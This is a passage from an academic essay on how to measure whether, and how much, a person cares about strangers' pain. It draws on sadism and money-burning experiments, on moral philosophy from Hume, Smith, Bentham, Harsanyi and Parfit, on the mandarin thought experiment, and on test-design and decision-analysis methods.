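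The weights are also not very stable. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer et al. studied destruction that costs the destroyer something. Jeon and Mago's review reports that the rate rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in groups. It also reports that Müller and colleagues reduced destruction almost to zero by describing the money as the group's common property. Blackwell and Diamond found that 22% of their participants destroyed money, but none did when they hugged before the game. Someone's willingness to pay in one of these games is therefore weak evidence of what they would pay in another.

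### Experiments with pain and noise

None of these experiments measured a preference for others' suffering. Losing a few euros may annoy somebody, but the participants could not choose how much the other person suffered. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) came closer in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* by asking psychology students how much they agreed with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" and then giving them opportunities to cause harm.

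In an experiment by Buckels and colleagues, 71 students chose between killing live pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. The bugs had names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie), and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. About 27% of the students chose to kill, and another 27% chose to help. Students whose sadism score was one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of making a more sadistic choice, but this result was not statistically significant without controls for gender and fear of bugs.

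Choosing to kill bugs doesn't show that a student put a negative weight on their suffering. Every option was unpleasant, and a student who hated cleaning toilets and was indifferent to bugs would also have killed them. The students' reports of how they felt are better evidence of pleasure. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported enjoying themselves more than those who chose another task.

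In the other experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who didn't exist. Whenever they won a round, they could send the opponent a blast of white noise of up to 90 decibels. The opponent always chose not to send any noise, so the students had nothing to avenge. Before each blast, 39 of the students had to do the tedious work of counting how often a letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense text. They could skip both the task and the blast.

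Students with higher sadism scores did this work more often (a correlation of 0.40). This kind of choice separates Otto from Vera, since someone indifferent to the opponent's discomfort would have skipped the letters. But the sample was small, and after Buckels and colleagues accounted for three related traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), the link with sadism was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Some students may also have hoped that the noise would slow their opponent down, which would make the harm a means of winning. And a few seconds of loud noise is far milder than an hour of severe pain, so a person who would work to deliver the noise might still pay to prevent the pain.

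Lobbestael, Wolf, Gollwitzer and Baumeister later used similar tasks with 120 people in Maastricht. According to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, 11% of them reported more pleasure after grinding bugs, and 20% did after sending noise to a person who was really an actor in a recorded video. People who scored high on coldheartedness enjoyed the grinding more, but they didn't grind more bugs. Enjoying harm is therefore different from choosing it, and w measures only the choice.

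### The zero in the social sum

A preference like Otto's can properly get a weight of zero in one calculation, when someone adds up the satisfactions of everyone affected to judge which outcome is best for everybody. That person has to decide how much Otto's satisfaction counts.

Suppose an hour of severe pain is as bad for a stranger as losing €300, and that Otto's w is −2, so the hour is worth €2 to him. If we allow euros to serve as a common measure of welfare, the hour changes the total by

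−300 + k·2

where k is the weight that the person doing the sum gives to Otto's satisfaction. With a k of 1, the total falls by 298, and with a k of zero it falls by 300, so the hour of pain is a bad thing on either view. But if 200 people like Otto watch, their satisfaction comes to 400. With a k of 1 the total then rises by 100, and the sum favours the torture.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, set k at 1. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that even the pleasure a malicious man takes in his enemy's pain is, taken by itself, as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity. The best argument for this is that the sum already counts the victim's pain as −300, so reducing the value of Otto's pleasure because of that pain would count it twice. Bentham could also say that malicious pleasures tend to lead to more pain,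 and that a public that watches torture for fun gives everyone a reason to be afraid. These further harms may outweigh the extra 100 in most real cases, but with enough spectators the sum still comes out in favour of the torture.

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference utilitarianism, set k at zero. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social sum. He argued that our moral obligations to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another. Otto remains a member of the moral community, so his own pain and his wish for a decent income count as much as anyone's, and only his hostile preferences are excluded. With k at zero, the total falls by 300 however many spectators there are.

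Harsanyi's rule requires someone to decide which preferences are hostile, and Zizzo and Oswald's experiment shows how hard that can be. A participant who burned another participant's undeserved gift may have been envious, in which case the rule excludes the preference. But they may instead have objected to an unfair procedure, and it is much less clear that a concern for fairness should be excluded.

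In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore counted the enjoyment of other people's pain among the great evils. In the formula, this amounts to a negative k rather than zero, although Moore would not have accepted a simple sum, because he held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. The appeal of his view shows when we compare two worlds in which a stranger suffers the same hour of pain, one where nobody knows and one where 200 people watch with delight. Many people think the world with the spectators is worse, whereas Harsanyi's rule ranks the two equally and Bentham's ranks it as better. A follower of Bentham can reply that we recoil from the spectators because people who enjoy pain usually go on to cause more of it, and that this isn't a reason to think their pleasure bad in itself.

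Whichever of these views is right, Otto's utility function is still U = m + 2·h(s). Harsanyi's exclusion of Otto's preference changes only k, which belongs to the person doing the sum, and not Otto's own w. A society that follows Harsanyi may refuse to sell Otto the stranger's pain, but he would still pay up to €2 for it if he could. Someone who entered Harsanyi's zero in Otto's own function would wrongly predict that he keeps his money.

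### Whether reason forbids a weight of zero or below

Harsanyi's rule also doesn't imply that Otto has made a reasoning error. Otto satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences, since he ranks every lottery by the expected value of m + 2·h(s). Vera satisfies them too, since she ranks every lottery by how much money she expects from it. If either of their weights is irrational, rationality must require more than consistency.

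In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on one finger is not going against reason. He argued that reason discovers what is true or false, and that a passion is neither, because it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. For Hume, a preference can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a false belief or when someone chooses means that won't achieve their end. Otto correctly believes that his euro will buy an hour of pain, so on Hume's view he makes no mistake.

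Preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger requires only a weight of zero on everybody else, not a negative one. Hume said it is equally compatible with reason to choose one's own total ruin to prevent the slightest uneasiness of a complete stranger, which would take an enormous positive weight. By his argument, then, no value of w is contrary to reason. But in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he doubted whether anyone had ever felt absolute, unprovoked and disinterested malice. Abbink and de Haan's players, none of whom paid to harm a partner who couldn't harm them, fit his doubt better than the Namibian herders do.

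Some Kantian philosophers have tried to show that consistency demands more than Hume allowed. Christine Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and that this commits them to valuing everyone else's. Allan Gibbard replied in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999) with the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor. This Caligula wants other people to suffer, and Gibbard could find no contradiction in his aims that would force him to change them, however long he reflected. On Gibbard's view, saying that Caligula ought to stop expresses our own rejection of such a life, even for the case in which we were Caligula, and we can reject it without finding it inconsistent.

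Sharon Street goes further and holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values, so an ideally coherent Caligula has most reason to torture people. She accepts this conclusion but tries to make it less shocking. She points out that real people are hardly ever like that, because nearly all of them have other values that conflict with cruelty, and that a being with no such values would seem alien to us. The rest of us would still have every reason to stop him. On her view, Otto may well be making a mistake by his own standards, but only if his love of cruelty conflicts with other things he cares about.

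Derek Parfit disagreed, because he believed that the nature of agony gives us reasons to want to prevent it, whatever we care about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday. Parfit called the preference irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony. If he is right, a preference can be consistent and well informed but still irrational, and Hume's defence of Otto fails.

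Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the man seems irrational partly because we imagine him as an ordinary person with an odd gap in his concerns. She argued that if we describe in detail someone whose indifference fits the rest of his outlook, it is far less obvious that he is making a mistake.

Someone could agree with Parfit about Tuesdays without condemning Vera, because the man's agony is his own. Vera can accept that everyone has a reason to avoid their own agony while denying that a stranger's agony gives her a reason to do anything. Parfit would answer that agony is bad because of what it is like to feel it, and that it is no less bad when somebody else feels it. The central disagreement is whether this is enough to give Vera a reason. Her choices can't settle it, because they can show that her weight is zero but not whether it ought to be.

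In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit held that people often have sufficient reason to favour themselves over strangers, even if another choice would be better from an impartial point of view. Vera could therefore sometimes be justified in putting her own money first. But that would not justify her ranking two outcomes equally when they bring her the same money and one of them contains an hour of a stranger's agony. She has no interest of her own to set against the pain, so on Parfit's view she has a reason to prefer the outcome without it and no reason to prefer the other.

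## Choices in which only the suffering differs

Hume argued in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* that nobody is wholly indifferent to other people's pain. He asked whether a man out walking would "tread as willingly on another's gouty toes", which are extremely tender, as on "the hard flint and pavement". The man has no quarrel with the sufferer and nothing to gain by hurting him. Hume thought the answer was obviously no. He concluded that we take other people's happiness and misery into account, and favour their happiness when we have nothing to gain from injuring them.

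Hume's argument needed only some benevolence, however little, so the man in the example can be very selfish. Sympathy, Hume wrote, is much fainter than our concern for ourselves, and fainter still towards people far away. Near the end of the *Enquiry* he allowed that benevolence might be too weak "to move even a hand or finger of our body", but held that it would still produce "a cool preference" for what helps mankind over what harms it when everything else was equal. He doubted that anyone would ever settle how much benevolence and how much self-love people have, because the evidence is scattered and open to many interpretations.

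In terms of the formula U = m − w·h(s), Hume held that everyone's w is above zero but did not say how large it is. His example suits that claim because the chooser gains the same either way, so only the sign of w affects the choice. A weight of a hundredth of a cent per hour leads to the same choice as one of €1,000 per hour.

Hume relied on what his readers would find in themselves, not on observations of walkers. His example is also an imperfect test, because even a walker who cared only about himself would avoid treading on gouty toes, since he might get shouted at or hit.

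### Setting up the comparison

A choice between two options that differ only in how much others suffer is an equal-cost comparison. For Vera, the tester can use these two:

- she gets €10 and a stranger suffers no pain
- she gets €10 and the stranger suffers an hour of severe pain

The money is easy to equalise, but the effort must be equal too. If the painless option takes an extra click, a concern too weak to justify that click won't show up in Vera's choice. She should also never meet the stranger or learn the outcome, and nobody should be able to trace her choice.

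The tester then repeats the comparison 20 times, with a new stranger each time. The painless option appears on the left in ten rounds and on the right in the other ten, in random order, and a coin toss decides which option Vera reads about first. The tester also mixes in some pairs that involve no pain, such as €10 against €10.01. If Vera doesn't reliably take the extra cent in these pairs, she is either not paying attention or doesn't care about a cent, and the tester needs to know that before interpreting her other answers.

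### Why one choice proves nothing

If Vera is indifferent, she will still pick the painless option half the time. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, made the general point that we shouldn't treat a person's choice between two acts as significant when they regard the acts as equivalent. Suppose the tester initially thinks Vera is equally likely to choose at random or to always pick the painless option. Seeing her pick it once should raise the probability that she always does so only from one half to two thirds.

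Twenty choices are much more informative. If someone picks at random, all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 choices are equally likely, and 21,700 of them (about 2%) contain at least 15 painless choices. The tester should set the threshold at 15 beforehand, because lowering it to 14 after seeing a score of 14 would raise a random chooser's chance of passing to almost 6%. Testing many people will still produce false positives, since about two in every 100 indifferent people will score 15 or higher.

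Choices in which only the suffering differs can also distinguish Otto from Vera. One choice isn't enough, but a long series is, because Otto should pick the painful option nearly every time.

A score below 15 doesn't show that w is zero. Someone who picks the painless option 90% of the time will score at least 15 in about 99% of tests, but someone who picks it 70% of the time will do so in only about 42%.

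A person with a preference may still go against it in three rounds out of ten. People often choose differently in what look like identical situations, as Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) point out in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. Besides indifference and an inability to decide, they consider experimentation, in which a person occasionally tries an option they like less. Mistakes and changes of mood can have the same effect. They give the example of someone who picks x over y 99 times out of 100. This person could be indifferent and break ties heavily in favour of x, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers x and sometimes slips. So if Vera picks the painful option once in 20 rounds, the tester shouldn't conclude that she is indifferent.

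### Habits and defaults

The 2% figure assumes that each choice is independent of the others. Suppose Vera is indifferent, picks an option at random in the first round and then repeats it to avoid having to think. She has an even chance of making 20 painless choices out of 20.

Because the painless option is on the left in ten rounds and on the right in ten, a habit of choosing one side doesn't change the expected number of painless choices. If Vera always chooses the left option, she makes exactly ten painless choices. If she chooses it 80% of the time, she can expect eight painless choices from the rounds where the painless option is on the left and two from the rest, again ten in total. Tossing a coin for the position in each round would be less reliable, since about one time in 50 the painless option would land on the left in 15 or more rounds, and a person who always chose left would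 then seem averse to suffering.

Shuffling doesn't help if Vera habitually picks whichever option contains the words "no pain". The tester can spread the rounds over several days, vary the wording and change the amounts, for example by offering one hour of pain against two, so that she has to compare the options afresh. When we define preference by choices, picking the lesser pain in every new setting counts as preferring it, even if she began on a whim.

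Defaults can mislead in both directions. If the painless option takes effect unless Vera changes it, an indifferent Vera may leave it alone in all 20 rounds and look averse to suffering. If the painful option is the default, she may leave that alone too and look like Otto. Someone with Hume's cool preference may do the same, because overriding the default means moving a finger. The tester should therefore set no default, make both options take the same key press and discard any round that Vera doesn't answer.

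### Telling indifference from incomparability

Vera might also score near ten because she can't compare the options. This is unlikely when one option contains an hour of pain and the other none, because someone who minds strangers' pain at all has nothing to weigh against it. It is more likely when the options contain different kinds of suffering. Suppose one stranger suffers an hour of severe pain in the first option, and a different stranger loses their sense of smell for a year in the second. Vera might pick each option about half the time because she cares about neither stranger, but a woman who cares about both might do the same because she can't tell which fate is worse.

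The tester could ask Vera whether she picked haphazardly. Savage strongly objected to asking, because he wanted to determine people's preferences from their decisions, at least in principle, and not from their answers to questions about their own minds. He suggested adding a small bonus to one of the options. If Vera is indifferent, she should take whichever option comes with an extra cent, first when the cent is added to the hour of pain and then when it is added to the loss of smell. If she can't compare the two, she may go on wavering even with the cent added.

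Philosophers call the reasoning behind this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang's version uses a lawyer and a philosopher, and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

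In symbols, let A and B be the two options and A⁺ be A with the bonus. The argument has three premises:

1. The person prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. The person prefers A⁺ to A.
3. The person does not prefer A⁺ to B.

If the person were indifferent between A and B, A⁺ would have to beat B, because A⁺ beats A and A would be exactly as good as B. This contradicts the third premise, so the person is not indifferent. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe the same pattern in repeated choices. If someone always picks y over z, but picks x half the time against y and half the time against z, indifference alone can't explain their random choices. The tester would see this pattern if y were z with a cent added.

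The second premise is why the test includes pairs such as €10 and €10.01. Savage admitted that his test begs the question to some extent, because it assumes that the tester knows what counts as a small bonus. A bonus can be too small to notice. Suppose Vera ignores differences of less than five cents. She will treat €10 and €10.04 as the same, and likewise €10.04 and €10.08, but she will take €10.08 over €10. Adding a cent wouldn't settle her choices even if she were indifferent to suffering, so the tester would need a larger bonus, such as ten cents. A bonus can also be too large. €1,000 would probably settle the choice even for the woman who can't compare pain with the loss of smell. Her choices are evidence of incomparability if she reliably takes a bonus when the options are otherwise identical, but the same bonus doesn't settle her choice between pain and the loss of smell.

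Philosophers disagree about what such a result shows. According to *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023), the argument assumes that preferences are transitive, but we could just as well assume that a person always either prefers one option or is indifferent. The same three premises would then show that their preferences are not transitive. The paper also cites a study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people do violate transitivity in hard cases like these. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects instead that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than" and "equally as good as". Some people may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and the comparison between two careers could be similarly indefinite.

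*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that two things can compare in a fourth way. One can be better than the other, worse or equally good, but the two can also be "on a par". Applied to the strangers, Chang's reasoning would start with losing one's sense of smell for a minute, which is clearly less bad than an hour of severe pain and so comparable with it. Adding one more minute to the loss should never suddenly make it incomparable with the pain, so a year's loss must be comparable too, even though it is neither better, worse nor equally bad. Boot rejects this and sides with Raz, who took the argument to show real incomparability.

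The tester can assess Vera's claim without resolving this dispute. If her weight is zero, she takes any extra cent she notices, and someone who keeps wavering doesn't do that, whichever of these accounts is right.

### Preferences that yield to any gain

Refusing the extra cent to prevent suffering rules out indifference, but taking it doesn't establish indifference. Suppose Lena cares about money first and strangers' suffering second, so she considers the suffering only when the money is exactly equal. Her preferences form a lexical ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If m is money and s is suffering, Lena prefers (m, s) to (m′, s′) if m is greater than m′, or if m equals m′ and s is less than s′. James Griffin calls this relation between two concerns "trumping", which the Stanford Encyclopedia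 of Philosophy explains as any amount of one thing, however small, being worth more than any amount of another, however large.

When both options pay €10, Lena always picks the painless one. If the tester adds a cent to the painful option, she picks that one instead. The next table compares her with four other people, assuming each of them notices a one-cent difference.

| Person | €10 either way | Extra cent with the hour of pain | Extra cent with no pain |
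|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, w = 0 | Either | Painful | Painless |
| Lena, with a lexical tie-breaker | Painless | Painful | Painless |
| Faintly averse, w = €0.005 per hour | Painless | Painful | Painless |
| Averse, w = €0.50 per hour | Painless | Painless | Painless |
| Unable to compare | Either | Either | Either |

If the tester looked only at the choices with an extra cent, Lena would seem indifferent, and so would the faintly averse person, for whom avoiding an hour of pain is worth half a cent. Only the choices with equal money show that they care about the pain at all. The three tests together still don't distinguish the two.

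No value of w describes Lena exactly. A weight of zero implies that she ranks the two €10 options equally, which she doesn't. With h(s) = s, any positive weight implies that enough hours of pain would make her turn down a cent, but no number of hours would. Vera takes any gain, whether for allowing suffering or for preventing it. This would prove that her weight is zero only if we already knew that the formula fitted her, because Lena is equally willing and the formula doesn't fit her.

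Lena also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that a change in the odds can always offset a difference between outcomes. She prefers €10.01 with an hour of pain to €10 without pain, and €10 without pain to €10 with an hour of pain. In a lottery between the best and worst of these outcomes, the pain is certain and she has some chance of the extra cent. The condition requires her to prefer the painless €10 once that chance is small enough. But if she ranks lotteries by their expected money first, she prefers the lottery even when the chance is one in a billion.

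Hume's benevolence that is too weak to move a finger could be like Lena's or like the faintly averse person's, because he said we may suppose it as weak as we like but didn't say whether enough misery would lead someone to move a finger.

### Vera's first answer

The tester gives Vera the 20 equal-cost comparisons, with €10 for her either way, and she picks the option without the stranger's hour of pain in 19 of them. Someone choosing at random would pick it at least 19 times in only about one in 50,000 tests. Vera picks it ten out of ten times when it is on the left and nine out of ten times when it is on the right, and neither option is a default.

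She claimed that strangers' pain never changes what she would choose. If the stranger's suffering alone moved her here, and not something else such as a wish to look decent, then that claim is false and her weight on the suffering isn't zero.

Vera could reply that she gave up nothing, because she had to pick one of the options and the money was the same, and that she would have let the stranger suffer for a cent. This is a weaker claim than the one she started with. It says only that she never gives up anything to spare strangers pain, and Lena could truthfully say the same. The 19 choices are consistent with this claim, but they would also be the same if Vera's weight were €0.001 or €1,000 per hour. To find out whether she has a weight or only a tie-breaker, the tester has to make her choose between money and sparing strangers far more than an hour of pain.

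## Multiplying the stakes to expose a small weight

Suppose the tester offers Vera a gain g that comes with s hours of severe pain for strangers. If she refuses, her utility is m. If she accepts, it is m + g − w·s, taking h(s) = s. She refuses only if refusing is at least as good for her:

m ≥ m + g − w·s

The money m cancels, which leaves w ≥ g/s. If she accepts, the upper limit from Otto's case applies, w ≤ g/s. The offer pays her g/s per hour of pain, so she turns it down if that is less than her own price, w, and accepts if it is more.

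The tester can make g/s very small by adding hours or shrinking the gain, which can expose a weight too small to notice in daily life. Suppose Vera's w is a tenth of a cent per hour, and one shirt costs €5 less than another because its makers suffered an extra hour of pain. She buys the cheaper shirt, since avoiding that hour is worth only a tenth of a cent to her. She would choose the same way in nearly all her purchases, and could honestly report that strangers' pain never affects what she does. But she would pay the extra €5 if making the cheaper shirt caused more than 5,000 extra hours of pain.

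The next table gives the number of hours above which people with different weights turn down a gain.

| w (euros per hour) | Gain of €0.01 | Gain of €1 | Gain of €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |

The gain can't shrink forever, because Vera has to notice it. The tester could offer her a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cent, worth a hundredth of a cent on average. But Baron (2000) notes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that people seem to treat all probabilities between zero and one as more alike than they are, so she might value that chance at much more than a hundredth of a cent. Adding hours of pain avoids this problem, although large numbers of hours are hard to imagine. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous pain, or one hour for everybody in a city of a million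 people.

Extreme offers are better at refuting indifference than at confirming it. If Vera ever refuses a gain because of the suffering, her w is above zero. If she accepts one cent for a million hours of suffering, her w could still be as high as a millionth of a cent per hour.

The chooser's sacrifice can also be pain instead of money. In *Your utility ratio*, the blogger salelder imagines two buttons, one that gives you a small electric shock and one that gives a similar shock to a number of strangers. Someone who would shock ten strangers to spare themselves, but not a hundred, weighs a stranger's shock at between a hundredth and a tenth of their own.

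### Smith's earthquake

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagines that an earthquake has swallowed up China and that the news reaches "a man of humanity" in Europe who has no connection with the country. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is and perhaps speculates about the effects on European trade. Then he returns to his business or amusements as calmly as if nothing had happened. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he wouldn't sleep tonight, but provided he has never seen the victims, he will snore "over the ruin of a hundred millions of his brethren".

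Smith then asks whether such a man would sacrifice the hundred million people to save his finger. He answers that human nature "startles with horror at the thought" and that the world at its most corrupt has never produced a villain who could consider it.

The man faces a choice only in the second half of the story. In the first half he can do nothing for the Chinese, so we can't tell from his sound sleep what he would give up for them. Smith even defends some of this calm a few paragraphs later, when he mocks "whining and melancholy moralists" who want us to grieve constantly for people we have never heard of. He argues that such grief would make us miserable without helping anyone.

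The man's refusal to sacrifice the Chinese sets only a very low minimum for his weight. Suppose he would pay up to €100,000 to keep his finger. If he gives it up for a hundred million people, he values each of their lives at no less than €100,000 divided by 100,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. A man who valued a stranger's life at half a cent would give up the finger, because the hundred million lives together would be worth €500,000 to him. So Smith could be right that nobody would sacrifice the Chinese to save a finger, even if most people cared almost nothing about each distant stranger.

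Smith thought that "reason, principle, conscience" explained the refusal, and explained more generally why people with such selfish feelings so often act generously. He ruled out benevolence, including concern for the Chinese, as a "feeble spark" too weak to overcome self-love. He compared conscience to eyesight. From his desk, the lawns, woods and mountains outside seemed only to cover a small window and to be much smaller than his room. He could judge the real sizes of the landscape and the room only by imagining himself about equally far from both. Similarly, a man comparing his finger with other people's lives has to look at both as a third person with no connection to either side would. He then sees that he is only one of many people and no better than any of the others.

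Smith's answer is that most of us would not put the finger first, but people who quote the story only as far as the snoring take him to mean that we would. The book chapter *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* also concentrates on the man's feelings, but with better reason. It reads the passage as an inquiry into whether news alone can make Europeans feel for people on another continent, and as a response to Hume's view that sympathy weakens with distance. This reading fits Smith's insistence that the man has no connection with China, but it concerns the half of the story in which Smith and Hume largely agree. They disagree about what explains the man's choice. Hume needed his faint benevolence only to settle cases in which we have nothing to lose, but Smith was explaining why people act well when they have something to lose, and he thought benevolence too weak for that.

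Smith's account of conscience supports two readings. If the man refuses because he sees the Chinese as his equals, he puts a positive weight on their lives, whatever he feels. But Smith also says that people on such occasions act from a love of "the grandeur, and dignity, and superiority of our own characters". A man who refused only for that reason might have no concern for the Chinese.

### The mandarin

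In the best-known French example of this kind, a person must weigh a fortune against a single death. *Killing a Chinese Mandarin* (Ginzburg, 1994) traces the example to the philosopher Denis Diderot. In a 1773 dialogue, Diderot suggested that a murderer who had fled to China would be too far away to see the corpse he had left bleeding by the Seine. He added that remorse may come less from horror at oneself than from fear of blame and punishment.

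This angered the Catholic writer Chateaubriand, who replied in *The Genius of Christianity* with a test on himself. He asked whether he would kill a man in China if he could do it by a mere wish, inherit the man's fortune in Europe, and be supernaturally certain that nobody would ever know. He tried to make the wish easier by exaggerating his own poverty and supposing that the man would die instantly and without pain, had no heir, was ill and unhappy, wanted to die, and had only a moment to live anyway. Chateaubriand reported that a voice within him still protested so loudly that he couldn't doubt the reality of conscience.

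Balzac turned the victim into an old mandarin, a high official of the Chinese empire. In his novel *Le Père Goriot*, the student Rastignac is tempted by a plan to get rich through a marriage and a murder. He asks his friend Bianchon whether he would kill the mandarin if all it took was a nod. Bianchon jokes that he is already on his thirty-third mandarin, asks whether this one is very old, and finally says no. Rastignac attributes the question to Rousseau, and Ginzburg blames Balzac for the many later writers who repeated the attribution.

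In *To Kill a Mandarin*, Landau (2005) has a magician offer you whatever you most want for yourself, such as youth, beauty or money. In return, you only have to lie in bed one night and inwardly consent to the death of a stranger in a distant country. Landau adds many conditions to Chateaubriand's, and each removes a consideration that could affect the choice.

| Stipulation | What it removes |
|---|---|
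| You have never met the victim or anyone of his nationality, and have nothing for or against them | Affection, loyalty and grudges |
| A wish, a nod or inward consent is enough | Effort, and disgust at physical violence |
| Nobody will ever connect you with the death | Fear of punishment, blame and disgrace |
| The death is quick, painless and unexpected | The victim's pain and fear |
| He has no heir, family or friends | Other people's grief and loss |
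| He has no special talents, and others can easily do his job | Loss to society |
| He is unhappy or ill, and has thought of suicide or wants to die | Some of what he would lose by dying |
| Everyone accepts a natural explanation of the death | Public panic |
| You may ask only for a selfish benefit, and not for your own life or an end to hunger | Moral reasons for accepting |

These conditions remove too much to test Vera's claim. Her w applies to hours of severe pain, and a painless death involves none, so s is zero and the formula predicts that she takes the fortune whatever w is. Anyone who refuses must care about something else, such as the stranger's life or the wrongness of killing. The test has to include severe pain, but it can keep the distance, the secrecy and the absence of any effect on other people.

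The size of the fortune also makes the mandarin case a poor test of indifference. If the fortune is €1 million, accepting it shows only that a person values the mandarin's life at no more than that. The same person might turn down €900,000 for his sake. Refusing is much more informative, because it shows a concern worth at least €1 million. In Smith's example the gain is small and the harm is enormous, so accepting would be strong evidence of indifference. A test that can detect faint concern needs to combine those stakes with the secrecy of the mandarin case.

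Landau asks what you would do, because he thinks it obvious that you shouldn't accept. He has asked large audiences on three continents, and reports that the vast majority admitted they would either kill the stranger or find it very hard not to. He concludes that fear of what other people would say restrains us far more than we like to think. But his majority combines people who would accept with people who would refuse after a struggle, and these two groups fall on opposite sides of the bound. His audiences also answered publicly, by raising their hands in a lecture hall, an inconsistency that Landau admits.

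Gilead (2007), in *Why not kill a mandarin?*, believes that very few people would accept the offer. He also argues that the thought experiment fails once we spell out "the mutual effect presupposition", which is that if one person acts wrongly, others will too, and the first will suffer for it. Nobody wants to be in the mandarin's position. Landau answered that this changes the thought experiment instead of clarifying it, because in his version nobody copies the killer or retaliates. He conceded that he couldn't prove how many people would accept, but pointed out that Gilead had no evidence either. He thought that even if only one person in ten would accept, we would have good reason to value the supervision of our neighbours.

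The formula supports Landau on the narrower point. If accepting brings Vera an expected loss of c, then accepting gives her m + g − c − w·s, so a refusal shows only that w ≥ (g − c)/s. When c is larger than g, this lower bound is negative, and even someone who cared nothing about the victim would refuse. The test therefore depends on the stipulation that accepting brings the chooser no loss. It is less clear whether people can believe this stipulation when they answer.

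### Weights that belong to a range

Whether salary matters more than holidays in choosing a job depends on how much salary and how many days are at stake. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, handle this with a standard method called swing weighting. They state the range of each attribute and ask the person to compare the change from worst to best on one attribute with the change from worst to best on another. In Baron's example, a respondent judges the difference between 5 and 25 days of holiday to be a fifth of the difference between $25,000 and $35,000 in salary. If every day counts the same as every other day, and every dollar the same as every other dollar, 20 days are worth $2,000 to this person. A range of only 10 days would be worth $1,000, or a tenth of the same salary range.

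In general, if the hours of pain range from zero to S and the money ranges from zero to M, then

swing weight of pain ÷ swing weight of money = w·S/M

Suppose again that Vera's w is a tenth of a cent per hour. An analyst asks her to give 100 points to the more important swing and to rate the other in whole points. If money ranges from €0 to €10 and pain from zero to one hour, the swing in pain is worth a hundredth of a point, which she rounds to zero. If pain instead ranges up to a million hours, its swing is worth €1,000 to her. Pain then gets 100 points and money gets one, although her preferences haven't changed.

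A zero on the smaller range therefore shows only that the hour of pain is worth less than half a point to Vera, which is 5 cents when €10 is worth 100 points. Her w could be anything below €0.05 per hour, including every weight in the table of hours above. When she says that strangers' pain counts for nothing, she may be reporting a rounded zero of this kind, based on the amounts of pain in her ordinary choices.

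### How people respond to the range

Swing weights and bounds are useful only if people attend to the amounts, and Baron reviews much evidence that they often don't. In a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, people said they would pay on average only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000.

The same habit could produce contradictory estimates of a weight on suffering. Suppose a man would pay €5 to spare strangers one hour of pain, and that each tripling of the hours adds 20% to what he would pay. He would then pay only about €50 to spare them a million hours. If he were offered €4 to allow one hour of pain, he would refuse, which implies that his w is at least €4 per hour. But he would accept €100 to allow a million hours, which implies that it is at most a hundredth of a cent per hour. Either he isn't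 attending to the number of hours, or the harm as he values it rises much more slowly than the hours do.

How the tester asks affects the answer. Baron describes a study by Fischer in which people assigned weights to ranges of salary and holidays. When the range of holidays doubled from 10 days to 20, the weight they gave it relative to salary didn't increase. Their weights came closer to doubling when they used swing weights, or when they adjusted the salary range until it mattered as much to them as the holidays. Baron and Greene reduced the problem further by letting people choose both amounts. They asked for an amount of tax and a percentage cut in national park land purchases that mattered equally, instead of asking how much tax someone would pay to prevent a 10% cut. The tester could ask Vera for a sum of money and a number of hours that matter equally to her.

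People also tend to judge a change as a proportion of some larger amount. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but very few would do so to save $5 on a $125 jacket. Baron found a similar effect among 53 people who traded travel time against price. Depending on the question, their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16 to $40 when they were buying a CD player for around $100, but that the same hour was worth about $29 to $76 for a television costing around $300.

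For this reason, an extra cent may seem smaller to Vera next to €10 than it would on its own. A large amount of suffering can also seem small next to a larger amount. In another of Baron's studies, people were less willing to pay for medical insurance that would cure a fixed number of patients when more patients would remain uncured. If the tester mentioned how much pain there is in the world, a million hours might seem negligible. It would be better for the tester to describe only the pain that depends on her choice.

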